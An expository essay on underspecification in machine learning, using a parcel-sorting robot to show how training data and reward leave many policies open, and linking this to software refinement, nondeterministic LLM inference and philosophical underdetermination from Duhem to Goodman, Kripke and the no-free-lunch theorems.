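# Underspecification of learned policies: how far training data and reward fix behaviour under small changes

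## What is specified when a policy is trained

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation a system may face. Engineers usually produce a policy by collecting data on situations, choosing a way to score behaviour in them, and running a program that adjusts the rule until the score is good. The data and the scoring method together make up the specification. Often many different rules reach the same good score, so the specification does not determine which of them the program will produce, and the policy is said to be underspecified. Rules with the same score can act differently in situations that differ slightly from those in the data.

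### Policies, rewards and losses

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as his first example of a policy. The situation is the temperature of the room, the actions are heater on and heater off, and one possible policy turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. The reward is a number that scores how things go, here 1 while the room is within 2° of 70 and 0 the rest of the time. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and shifts the policy towards those that bring more reward over time. Even this policy is slightly underspecified, because in a room that heats and cools slowly, a threshold of 69° could collect exactly as much reward as a threshold of 70°.

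The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), treats the policy as sufficient on its own to determine what an agent does. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a deterministic policy gives one action for each state, $A_t = \pi(S_t)$, and a stochastic policy gives each action a probability that depends on the state, $\pi(a \mid s) = \mathbb{P}(A_t = a \mid S_t = s)$. Stochastic policies are useful because an agent that always takes the same action may never discover a better one, and because a predictable player is easy to exploit in a game.

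Supervised learning uses a loss instead of a reward. Each training situation comes with the right answer, and the loss measures how far the system's output is from that answer. For example, a person might mark 1,000 e-mails as spam or not spam to train a filter. With the simplest loss, which counts one point per mistake, a filter that misjudges 20 of those e-mails has an average loss of 0.02. The filter is also a policy, and its actions are the labels it assigns.

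A language model is also a policy. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) accordingly uses "model" and "policy" interchangeably. When developers train a language model on human judgements, they usually count the entire reply as one action. The reward then comes from a reward model, which, as Lambert explains, is itself trained on people's preferences.

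### A robot that sorts parcels

Suppose a robot sorts parcels from a conveyor belt into bin A or bin B. Its sensors register three yes/no features: whether the parcel is heavy, whether it is red, and whether a lamp above the belt is on. The designers want heavy parcels in bin A and light ones in bin B, so the robot gets a reward of 1 for each parcel it puts in the right bin and 0 for each it puts in the wrong one. During training, every heavy parcel is red and no light parcel is. The lamp goes on and off regardless of the parcel's weight or colour.

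Three yes/no features make 2³ = 8 possible situations, and only 4 of them occur in training: a heavy red parcel with the lamp on or off, and a light parcel that is not red with the lamp on or off.

With $n$ states and $m$ actions there are $m^n$ deterministic policies, a count that appears in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026). The robot faces eight situations and chooses between two bins in each, so it has 2⁸ = 256 possible policies. Each of the four training situations eliminates the half of the remaining policies that use the wrong bin there, which leaves 16 that all earn full reward. These 16 differ only in the four situations that never occur in training, where either bin is allowed, giving 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

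Four of the 16 policies ignore the lamp. Such a policy assigns a bin to each of the four combinations of weight and colour. Training fixes two of these and leaves two free, which gives 2² = 4 possible rules for what goes into bin A: heavy parcels; red parcels; parcels that are both heavy and red; parcels that are heavy, red or both.

| Parcel | Occurs in training | "Heavy" | "Red" | "Heavy and red" | "Heavy or red" |
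|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, red | yes | A | A | A | A |
| Light, not red | yes | B | B | B | B |
| Light, red | no | B | A | B | A |
| Heavy, not red | no | A | B | B | A |

The other 12 depend on the lamp somewhere outside the training situations. Some look odd when written out, but one quite natural policy uses bin A when at least two of the three features are present. It sorts every training parcel correctly, and the lamp never affects its choice in training. But it sends a light red parcel to B when the lamp is off and to A when the lamp is on. Allowing stochastic policies makes the set infinite, since any probabilities in the four missing situations are compatible with full reward in training.

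Painting a light parcel red changes one of its three features. Two of the four rules in the table send the repainted parcel to bin A, and two do not. The 16 policies that fit the data also split evenly, eight against eight, because each policy that sends this parcel to bin A has a counterpart that differs only in this situation. The same even split occurs for every situation missing from training.

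As a written rule, the reward settles where the painted parcel should go, because the parcel is light and would earn the point in bin B. But training uses the reward only on parcels that arrive, and on those a reward for putting *red* parcels in bin A would have produced the same numbers.

### Support and the held-out test

The training distribution is the set of probabilities with which situations occur in training, and its support is the set of situations with probability above zero. Suppose a quarter of the robot's parcels fall into each of the four training situations. If heavy red parcels make up nine tenths of Monday's delivery and ordinary light ones the rest, the distribution has changed but the support has not, so all 16 policies still earn full reward. This conclusion does not extend to the painted parcel, which lies outside the support.

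More data of the same kind would not help, because the chance of a light red parcel is zero however many parcels the designers collect. A larger sample only makes it less likely that a situation that can occur is missed by chance. Among 20 parcels, the chance that a given one of the four training situations never appears is (3/4)²⁰, about 0.3 percent, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

The usual check, a held-out test, does not reveal the problem either. The designers set aside a random part of the data, train the policy on the rest, and score it on the part they set aside. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page on *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. The test is good at exposing a policy that has merely memorised its examples. It cannot distinguish between the robot's 16 policies,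 because the held-out parcels come from the same belt, where heavy parcels are always red.

Data sets of photographs have the same structure on a larger scale. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, point out that pictures of birds mostly show nature in the background and pictures of cars mostly show cities, so either the object or the background is often enough to predict the label. A bird in a street scene separates these two cues, as the painted parcel does in the earlier example. They add that the right feature to use depends on the task. A classifier should identify animals by shape, but for traffic signs or medical images the designers may want it to use colour or texture. If shape always coincides with colour or texture in a data set, the data can't show which one the classifier should use.

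### What the rest of the pipeline contributes

Some policy does come out of training, so something picks one of the 16. The training pipeline is everything that produces the policy: the specification, the architecture (the form of the model), the optimiser that adjusts the model's internal numbers, the order of the data, any earlier training, and the random seed. Teney and colleagues describe the ordinary workflow for a classifier in four steps. The designers split the data at random into a training part and a validation part. They choose a class of models, for instance by fixing a neural architecture. They then minimise the average loss on the training part,

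$$\mathcal{R}(f, \mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}(y, f(x)),$$

and finally use the score on the validation part to revise their earlier choices by trial and error. If the loss counts wrong bins, this average is zero for all 16 of the robot's policies on both parts of the data, and no step of the procedure distinguishes between them on purpose.

The random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's initial weights and the order of the examples. Nobody chooses a seed for its effect on how a policy handles a small change, such as parcels being painted, but it may have one. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) lists seeds, data order and hardware among the arbitrary choices that may affect a finished model's properties.

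Other influences are systematic. Inductive bias is whatever makes a pipeline prefer one policy among those that fit the data equally well. A person who sees 2, 4, 6 and writes 8 next has an inductive bias, since infinitely many other formulas also produce 2, 4, 6. Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), covers any basis for choosing between generalisations other than "strict consistency with the observed training instances". The same review credits Mitchell with a proof that a learner without such a bias cannot do better than memorisation. The robot's tied vote is a small example of this result. With all 256 policies available and no preference among them, the four training situations give no information about the other four.

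*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) distinguishes restriction biases, which exclude policies outright, from soft biases, which only rank them. If the robot's designers allow only policies that use a single feature, two of the 16 remain, "heavy" and "red". If they allow all 16 but prefer those that use fewer features, "heavy" and "red" rank first, "heavy and red" and "heavy or red" come next, and the 12 lamp-dependent policies come last, because each of them needs all three features. A preference for simplicity therefore favours policies that ignore the lamp, but it doesn't choose between weight and colour, which is the choice the designers care about. Some other part of the pipeline has to settle that.

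### The definition of an underspecified pipeline

The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified because it has infinitely many solutions. A program that returns x = 3, y = 7 has made a choice that the equation does not determine. The current use of "underspecified" in machine learning goes back to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), which applies the term to any pipeline that can return many predictors that score equally well on held-out data from the training domain. A predictor is a policy in the sense used above. In the journal version, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) explain that a pipeline is the full procedure for training and validating a predictor, and they require the predictors to be distinct. They present experiments on repeated training as evidence that such pipelines are common.

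They also separate underspecification from a structural mismatch between the training domain and the place of use. If a broken scale had led the designers to reward the wrong bins, there would be a structural mismatch, and every policy with full reward would be a bad one. The robot's actual case is underspecification, because the policy the designers want is among the 16 that fit, but nothing guarantees its selection.

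The 2020 definition concerns what a pipeline *can return*. If a pipeline's inductive bias favours colour so strongly that every seed yields the policy "red", the pipeline is not underspecified by that definition, even though 15 other policies also fit the data and reward and the robot will missort the painted parcel every time. D'Amour and Heller give a looser account that covers this case, in which underspecification is the gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and the requirements the pipeline enforces. Teney and colleagues similarly describe a gap between the information in a data set and the information that the desired performance requires. For the robot, it seems cleanest to call the specification underspecified, since 16 policies satisfy it, and to treat how much the outcome varies from run to run as a separate matter.

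Teney and colleagues propose a measure. Within a class of models, they take the largest subset whose members all have low training and validation loss but give different predictions outside the training distribution, and divide its volume by the volume of the whole class. If we count policies instead of measuring volumes, and drop the requirement for different predictions, the robot's figure is 16 out of 256, or one in sixteen. That requirement makes the measure very strict, because any two models in the subset must disagree on nearly every input outside the training distribution, and with only two bins, no three policies can all disagree with one another about the same parcel.

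Later work has largely kept the 2020 sense. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) repeats the definition and credits it to the same group, and *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) applies the idea to a clinical model for prostate cancer. Reinforcement learning has an unrelated technical use of the word, which describes the environment rather than how many policies fit. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026), an "underspecified" decision process is an environment with free parameters, such as the layout of a maze, that a teacher program sets to create new training tasks.

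### The question in three parts

For the robot, the training data and reward fix the action in exactly four of the eight situations, provided that training reaches full reward. Nobody can list every possible input for a system that takes photographs or pages of text, so determining how far training data and reward fix its behaviour under small changes requires theorems with stated assumptions or experiments.

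The rest of the training pipeline can also affect which rule a policy learns. If the architecture, the optimiser and earlier training reliably lead to "heavy", the 15 alternatives are mathematically possible but matter little in practice. If the rule depends on the random seed, two robots from the same factory may sort the painted parcel differently. If the pipeline reliably leads to "red", all the robots will make the same mistake.

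The size of a change, counted in altered features, is a poor guide to whether training has fixed the action. Painting the light parcel red and switching the lamp each change one feature, but only the paint takes the robot outside the support of the training data. Replacing a light parcel that is not red with a heavy red one changes two features and stays inside the support.

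## Determinism, run-time randomness and underspecification

Sixteen policies satisfy the parcel robot's training data and reward. Software engineers have a standard way to describe such a situation: they take the meaning of a specification to be the set of all systems that satisfy it. Herrmann, Krahn and colleagues (2014), in *An Algebraic View on the Semantics of Model Composition*, write this as a function

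$$sm: M \to \wp(S),$$

where $M$ contains the specifications, $S$ contains all possible systems, and $\wp(S)$ contains every subset of $S$. Their example is a diagram of a program with one class, "Person", which has a text attribute "name". Any program with such a class satisfies the diagram, whatever other classes and attributes it has. A specification is consistent if at least one system satisfies it, and it carries no information if every system does. The robot's specification lies in between, with 16 systems out of 256.

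Herrmann and colleagues also warn that a tool translating such a diagram directly into code has to add decisions the diagram does not contain. Similarly, a training pipeline adds decisions that the data and reward do not contain when it turns them into one policy.

### Choosing once and choosing on every run

Suppose a shop wants a routine that sorts orders by price, lowest first. Anna's order costs 5, Ben's costs 3 and Clara's costs 5. Ben's must come first, but the specification allows the other two in either order. One programmer's routine keeps tied orders in order of arrival, and another's reverses them. Both routines are deterministic. A third programmer's routine breaks ties at random, so Anna's order comes before Clara's on some runs and after it on others. All three routines satisfy the specification.

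The specification is underspecified because it leaves a choice to the programmer. The routine with the coin is also nondeterministic because it makes the choice again on every run. Sometimes designers require run-time variation rather than merely allow it. In *Refinement II*, Stølen (2021) distinguishes underspecification, where the designers consider the alternatives equivalent, from inherent nondeterminism, where all the alternatives must remain possible in the finished system. The shop needs the routine with the coin if it ships orders in sorted sequence and wants to treat tied customers fairly.

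Engineers usually get from a loose specification to a program by refinement. A specification $m_2$ refines $m_1$ if every system that satisfies $m_2$ also satisfies $m_1$, written $sm(m_2) \subseteq sm(m_1)$, where $sm(m)$ is the set of systems that satisfy $m$. Adding the rule "tied orders keep their sequence of arrival" refines the shop's specification because it excludes the reversing routine and the coin and admits no new systems. *Automata Describing Object Behavior* (Rumpe and Klein, 2014) uses the same inclusion and describes refinement as the reduction of underspecification or nondeterminism, without distinguishing between them.

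### Gaps and forks

A specification can leave a case open because it has no rule for that case or because its rule allows several outcomes. Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, define both for the standards that govern 5G mobile networks. They model a device as a machine that moves to a new state when it receives a message $m$ in state $s$. Let $\Delta^{\text{spec}}(s,m)$ be the set of next states that the standard allows. If the set has exactly one member, the standard determines the next state. If it is empty, the case is a gap, and if it has two or more members, the case is a fork. An implementation conforms if it is a deterministic refinement of the standard.

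A mobile network can command a base station to free some of a phone's data sessions, but the standard has no rule for a command that names a session which is no longer active. OpenAirInterface, an open-source implementation, skips the inactive session and frees the others. Another implementation, srsRAN, rejects the command and disconnects the phone. The rules for the internet's domain name system also leave a choice open, because an accepted update must increase a serial number but may increase it by any positive amount. After one update with three changes, the servers BIND and Knot had increased the number by one and Technitium by three.

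The painted parcel falls into a gap because no training example covers it. The robot would face a fork if the designers also trained it on damaged parcels and gave it the point for either bin. Rumpe and Klein treat a missing transition as permission for any behaviour, which they call chaos, even though the set of allowed next states is empty. Training data is similarly permissive, since no example penalises anything the robot does in the four missing situations. For a system that takes photographs, nearly every possible input lies in such a gap, because the training set contains only finitely many pictures.

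### Why the set of allowed behaviours is not enough

For the shop's tied orders, the set of allowed behaviours has the same two members, "Anna first" and "Clara first", whether the shop is happy with any fixed rule or wants a fair coin toss. If it wants a coin toss, refinement by inclusion wrongly accepts a routine that always puts Anna first.

Rumpe and Klein go further: "The difference between nondeterminism and underspecification can not be observed." They describe an object by a set of functions, each mapping a complete history of incoming messages to a complete history of replies. If a routine puts Anna first on Monday and Clara first on Tuesday, it may have chosen at random, but a deterministic routine that alternates would leave the same record. An engineer who can reset the routine to an earlier state and run it again can often tell whether it is random or deterministic. This test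 shows how that one routine works but doesn't reveal what its designers intended.

A richer notation can record the intention. The design method STAIRS has one operator, "alt", for choices left to the implementer and another, "xalt", for alternatives that the system must preserve (*Underspecification, Inherent Nondeterminism and Probability*, 2006). *Required Behavior of Sequence Diagrams* (2010) describes the mathematics. A specification is a set of obligations, all of which the system must meet. Each obligation is a set of acceptable behaviours, leaving aside forbidden ones. If $A$ means "Anna first" and $C$ means "Clara first", then $\{\{A, C\}\}$ contains one obligation, which either order meets, whereas $\{\{A\}, \{C\}\}$ contains two, so both orders must be possible.

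The choice of loss or reward can determine whether training specifies how random a model's output should be. Suppose that a certain passage in a language model's training data continues with "Queens" 70 percent of the time and with "New York City" 30 percent of the time. The usual loss for predicting text is lowest when the model gives these continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the developers instead use a reward of 1 for either continuation, a model that chooses "Queens" with probability $p$ and "New York City" otherwise gets an average reward of $p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 1 = 1$. The average is the same for every value of $p$, including 0 and 1, where the model always gives the same answer.

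### The argument from determinism

A network with fixed weights computes a mathematical function, which has exactly one output for each input. The network's behaviour is therefore determined for every possible input, including inputs that nobody has tried. One might argue from this that a trained network can't be underspecified.

The steps up to "determined" are correct if we set run-time variation aside, and they hold even for a language model if we count its list of probabilities as the output. The mistake is in the last step, which moves from "determined by the weights" to "specified by the designers". To see it, we need to keep three relations apart: from the specification to the policy, from the full pipeline to the policy, and from the policy to the action. Write $D$ for the training data and reward, $e$ for everything else in the pipeline, $T$ for the training program and $x$ for a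 situation. Then

$$\pi = T(D, e), \qquad a = \pi(x).$$

If the training program and the policy are both deterministic, then $D$, $e$ and $x$ together fix the action $a$. But $D$ and $x$ alone may not fix it, since the same $D$ with a different $e$ may produce a different policy. Similarly, a taxi meter computes the fare from the distance and the time of day by a deterministic rule, but the distance alone doesn't determine the fare.

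For example, suppose that training with seed 1 produces the policy "heavy" and training with seed 2 produces "red". Each robot sends the light parcel painted red to the same bin every time, but the two robots use different bins. Repeating the training with seed 2 on an identical setup produces "red" again, but the data and reward still allow both policies. We need experiments with repeated training to find out how often real pipelines behave like this, because we can't infer it from determinism.

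Determinism doesn't follow from a complete specification either. The shop could require a fair coin for every tie, which would fully specify the probabilities and guarantee that the output varies. All four combinations are possible:

| | Same output on every run | Output may vary between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Specification settles the behaviour | All prices differ | Shop requires a fair coin for ties |
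| Specification leaves the behaviour open | Ties left open; routine keeps sequence of arrival | Ties left open; routine tosses a coin |

A defender of the argument could reply that the specification should include the whole pipeline, down to the seed and the hardware, so that a deterministic pipeline picks out exactly one policy. But training could then never produce a wrong policy. If seed 2 is part of the specification, the robot that puts the painted parcel in the wrong bin does exactly what the designers specified. People want a specification partly so that they can check a system against it for faults, and they can't do this if any policy that training produces is correct by definition.

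Determinism is useful for testing. If the designers put a painted parcel on the belt once and record the bin, they know what this robot will do with every parcel that looks the same to its sensors. But they don't learn what another robot trained on the same data would do, and they can only run the test if they think of painting a parcel.

### Variation while a language model runs

Language models often give different replies to the same prompt, and most of this variation is deliberate. A program called a sampler picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the sampler favours probable tokens. At temperature 0, the sampler always picks the most probable token, so the replies should be identical.

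In practice, a model can give different replies to the same prompt at temperature 0. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies had the same first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

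The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them matters. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and it splits up long sums differently for batches of different sizes, which changes the last digits of the results. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how these small differences spread through the model's layers and over successive tokens until they change the text. In models that send each token through only some of their sub-networks, other people's requests can also affect which sub-networks are used, according to *DiFR* (2025).

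Thinking Machines point out that the server can count as deterministic, because it gives the same replies whenever it receives the same set of requests. A single user can still get different replies to the same request, because the replies also depend on other people's requests, which the user neither sees nor controls. Whether the system is nondeterministic therefore depends on whether we count those other requests as part of the input.

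Engineers can remove this variation, but the model then runs more slowly. Thinking Machines rewrote the kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 replies were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, producing 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26. Single operations can slow down much more. *CoRun* (2026) measured a slowdown of up to 36.2 times for matrix multiplication and proposes controlling how the server schedules requests instead.

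Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have modes of this kind, but Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, found that these modes do not always work. They compared all of a model's scores for the next token, bit by bit, while varying how the server handled the request. Three of the four configurations they tested matched in every comparison with Llama3.1-8B, but none did with Gemma3-4B. When the server processed a prompt in pieces of different sizes, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in 0 of 90 comparisons. Such a mismatch may be too small to change the chosen token. The paper's own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

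Qin and colleagues define inference on a fixed model and setup as deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state always get the same scores and tokens, for as many tokens as both replies have generated so far. They add that this doesn't specify correct function, since a system can meet the definition and still produce the wrong tokens. For example, a program that gave the same one-word reply to every prompt would be deterministic in this sense. The definition also compares only identical prompts, so it allows any change in the reply if a user adds a comma.

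Removing run-time variation therefore does not reduce underspecification. It rules out none of the robot's 16 policies counted earlier, because all of them are deterministic. For the language model, the repair ensures that one set of weights always gives the same reply to the same prompt, but another set that fits the training data equally well might consistently give a different one. The spread of replies from one model also does not measure how many policies fit the data. The 80 replies about Feynman all came from one model, and a model that gives the same reply 1,000 times may be one of many that fit.

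Run-time variation can, however, affect which policy comes out of training. In reinforcement learning, a language model usually learns from its own replies, and developers often use one program to generate the replies and another to update the weights. In an experiment on mathematics problems, Thinking Machines found that the reward collapsed partway through training when they did not correct for numerical differences between the two programs. Training went smoothly when they applied a correction, and also when they made the two programs agree to the last bit. The data and reward allow the same policies in all three cases, even though the numerical differences affected the result of training.

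### Openness with and without a preference

An underspecified sorting routine is often harmless. If an accountant only wants to add up the prices, it doesn't matter whether Anna or Clara comes first. But someone who sorts their e-mails by date and then by sender may expect each sender's messages to stay in date order. A routine that scrambles ties will sort the e-mails by sender but lose the date order.

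Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, describe this difference for requests in ordinary language. Each request comes with explicit constraints $C_{\text{exp}}$, which it states, and implicit constraints $C_{\text{imp}}$, which the user intends but leaves unstated. The acceptable outputs are those that satisfy both:

$$[\![T]\!] = \{\, y : c(y) = 1 \text{ for every } c \in C_{\text{exp}} \cup C_{\text{imp}} \,\}.$$

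If the user has no preference about some property, the paper calls this indifferent underspecification, and variation in that property is acceptable. If the user has a preference but hasn't stated it, a result that doesn't match it is a failure. The user may have a clear intention and rely on shared knowledge to convey it, or may discover a preference only on seeing the result. The user may also trust someone else's judgement, as a manager does who tells an engineer to "handle the deployment" but would still find some choices unacceptable.

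The same test works for the robot. The designers want it to sort by weight alone, a preference that covers all four missing situations and that only one of the 16 policies satisfies. If heavy parcels without red paint could instead go into either bin, the preference would cover only the two situations with a light red parcel. Four of the 16 policies would then be acceptable, and the designers would have no reason to choose among them. The specification is defective in both cases because it allows policies that violate the preference. It would not be defective if all 16 were acceptable.

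Designers who are indifferent between two options may still want the choice to be consistent. They may not care which bin the damaged parcels go into, as long as every robot in the depot uses the same one. A specification that accepts either bin doesn't capture this preference. This problem is common in communication standards, because devices from different manufacturers have to work together.

A specification's text does not always show whether its writers preferred one of the behaviours it allows. Dang and colleagues gave two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, whole communication standards and asked them to list underspecified cases. Of the 530 findings, 244 were genuine, but in another 185 the language models mistook freedom that the standard grants on purpose for a failure to specify. One of these findings included a quotation of the clause that leaves the decision to the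 network operator. The researchers' own state-machine model can't settle such cases either, because it only finds where a standard leaves behaviour open, and a person has to decide whether to specify it.

Designers can also leave a choice open on purpose even though they care how it is settled. Computer Things' *Nondeterminism in Formal Specification* (2024) gives the example of a login system whose early design allows either of two outcomes, "log in" or "reject", for any attempt. This lets designers study what happens after each outcome before anyone has decided how to check passwords. A program that admits everybody fits this design, though nobody wants it, and the engineers rule it out later by adding the password check. A training pipeline also narrows many candidate policies to one, but an unstated preference can affect the result only if something in the pipeline, such as earlier training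 or a written description of the wanted behaviour, happens to reflect it.

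## Philosophical arguments from underdetermination applied to learning

Only one of the 16 policies that fit the robot's data sorts by weight alone, which is what the designers want. Philosophers have long discussed this kind of problem as underdetermination, where the evidence fits more than one theory and the theories contradict one another. The book chapter *Underdetermination in Science* begins with the example of someone who comes home and finds the balcony door open. They may have forgotten to close it, the wind may have forced it, or their partner may have come home early, and the open door fits all three explanations.

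Three claims about such rivals are easy to confuse. The weakest is that a rival exists, meaning that some policy other than "heavy" fits all the training data. A stronger claim is that the rivals are rationally equal, so nobody has a good reason to prefer "heavy" to, say, "red". The third is a different kind of claim, that a rival is reachable, meaning that a real training run has an appreciable chance of producing it.

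Counting is enough to show that 15 rivals to "heavy" exist. Whether they are as justified as "heavy" depends on what counts as a good reason, and whether training can produce them depends on the pipeline. These two questions are independent. One pipeline might produce "heavy" every time even if nobody could justify preferring it, and another might produce "red" although the designers have excellent reasons against it.

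### Duhem and Quine on theory and evidence

The physicist Pierre Duhem gave the classic statement of the problem in 1906. As *Underdetermination in Science* reconstructs his argument, a hypothesis in physics yields a prediction only together with other assumptions, for example about how the measuring instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the experiment does not show which. A physicist also cannot prove a hypothesis by eliminating its competitors, because the physicist "is never sure he has exhausted all the imaginable assumptions". Experiments may therefore leave several incompatible theories unrefuted.

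W. V. O. Quine extended this in 1951 from physics to all knowledge. He compared our beliefs to a web that touches experience only at its edge. When an observation conflicts with the web, we can keep any belief by changing enough of the others, even the rules of logic if necessary. Quine later distinguished holism, the view that we can test statements only in groups, from underdetermination, which also requires that incompatible groups pass the same tests.

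Suppose an engineer believes that only heavy parcels belong in bin A, and then finds a training record with a low weight and the label "bin A". She can give up her belief, or blame the scale or the person who wrote the label. The robot's training program treats the readings and rewards as correct, so it can't resolve a conflict by rejecting the data. Duhem's point about unimagined alternatives doesn't apply to the robot either, since we can list all 256 of its policies, but 16 of them still fit the data.

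Duhem and Quine thus argue that rivals exist, Quine much more sweepingly. Some later philosophers wanted a rival for every theory and wrote recipes for making one. André Kukla's recipe is to say that a theory holds only while somebody is observing and that other laws apply the rest of the time. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin object that such a rival takes all its predictions from the original and that the part it adds has no observable consequences. John Norton suspects that a rival so easy to make may be the original theory in different words.

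These objections have little force against rival policies. Any two of the robot's 16 policies put at least one kind of parcel in different bins, so they can't be the same rule in different words, and anyone can observe the difference. Kukla's recipe has a counterpart among policies in the rule "sort by weight while an inspector is watching and by colour otherwise". But a policy can follow that rule only if its input shows whether an inspector is watching, and the robot's three sensors don't show this.

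### Goodman's "grue"

Nelson Goodman published his "new riddle of induction" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954). An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If a generalisation gains support just from having many instances and no exceptions, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have equal support, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after the date. Goodman concluded that we can't judge whether to rely on a generalisation from its logical form and instances alone. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, draw the consequence that even if we knew that extrapolating past patterns is justified, we would not know which pattern to extrapolate.

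A similar construction uses the lamp above the conveyor belt. Call a parcel "reavy" if the lamp is off and the parcel is heavy, or if the lamp is on and the parcel is red. In training, every heavy red parcel is reavy and no other parcel is. Sending reavy parcels to bin A therefore earns full reward in training, as does sending heavy parcels there. But under the "reavy" policy, a light red parcel goes to bin B when the lamp is off and to bin A when it is on. The lamp was on for many of the training parcels, but these didn't distinguish the two policies, because weight and colour agreed on them too. The data do exclude a cruder rule that reverses the bins whenever the lamp is on, since it would have sent heavy red parcels to bin B during training.

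One might object that "reavy" is an artificial property because its definition mentions the lamp. Goodman answered the same objection about "grue" by arguing that which properties count as artificial depends on which words we start with. We can call a parcel "hed" if it is red while the lamp is off or heavy while the lamp is on. Someone who grew up with the words "reavy" and "hed" would have to define "heavy" as "reavy while the lamp is off and hed while it is on", so to them "heavy" would be the artificial property.

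The choice of words matters for a machine as well. When the robot's sensors register weight and colour, a preference for policies that use few features favours rules that ignore the lamp. If its three sensors instead registered reavy, hed and lamp, the policy "reavy" would need one sensor and the policy "heavy" would need all three, so the same preference would favour rules that change with the lamp.

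Goodman's argument supports rational equality only in the limited sense that the data and the logical form of the rules give no reason to prefer "heavy" to "reavy". He thought we have another reason to prefer "green" to "grue", because people have used "green" in many successful predictions and have hardly used "grue". Whether training could reach the "reavy" rule is a separate question. The two vocabularies are logically symmetrical, but the robot has a scale and no detector for reaviness, so its training program may treat the two rules differently.

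### Kripke's "quus"

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines a person who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. The person answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person has always meant another function, "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57, \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

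All the person's past sums fit both functions. If the person meant the second function, the answer that agrees with that past meaning is 5.

The person may reply that they meant a procedure, such as putting two heaps of marbles together and counting the result. But they have counted only finitely many heaps, so the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. They may instead point to their disposition to answer 125. Kripke replies that a person's dispositions are also finite and include dispositions to make mistakes. The meaning of "plus" is also supposed to determine what somebody should say, and a disposition shows only what they will say. The sceptic concludes that no fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus.

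Suppose the robot's designers have never judged a light red object under a lit lamp. Kripke's sceptic would ask what makes it true that by "heavy" they meant heavy and not reavy. If nothing does, there is no correct bin for the painted parcel while the lamp is on, and the robot can't make a mistake with it. Goodman asks how we can choose between two generalisations, but Kripke's sceptic goes further and denies that there is a fact about which one is correct.

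The sceptic's argument is weaker if the question is only which policy a finished robot follows. The robot faces only eight situations, and the bin it uses in each one determines which of the 256 deterministic policies it has. But whether one of its choices is a malfunction still depends on what the designers intended, as Kripke argues about calculating machines.

Kripke's argument starts from the existence of rival rules that fit the same past answers, and ends with a radical version of the claim that these rules are equally rational to adopt. It gives no reason to think that a learner could actually end up following one of the rivals. Kripke never doubts that people who know how to add will answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57.

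### The no-free-lunch theorems

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, from the 1990s, formulate a similar doubt mathematically. They assume that a learning algorithm is a function that takes training data and returns a policy, that its score counts only errors in situations absent from the training data, and that every rule that might be correct has equal weight.

For the robot, 16 possible correct rules remain after training, and four situations are unseen. Whichever policy the algorithm returns, it makes no errors in those four situations under one of the 16 rules, one error under four, two under six, three under four, and four under one. The average number of errors is

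$$\frac{0 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 4 + 2 \cdot 6 + 3 \cdot 4 + 4 \cdot 1}{16} = 2,$$

so on average the robot gets half of the unseen situations wrong, as it would by tossing a coin. Sterkenburg and Grünwald work through the same kind of case with bowls of oats that have three yes/no features, six of the eight possible bowls being in the training data. They state the general result as

$$\mathbb{E}_{f^* \sim \mathcal{U}}\big[L_{\bar S}(A(S))\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

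Here $A(S)$ is the policy that algorithm $A$ returns for the training sample $S$, $L_{\bar S}$ is its error rate outside the sample, and $\mathcal{U}$ gives equal weight to every possible correct rule $f^*$.

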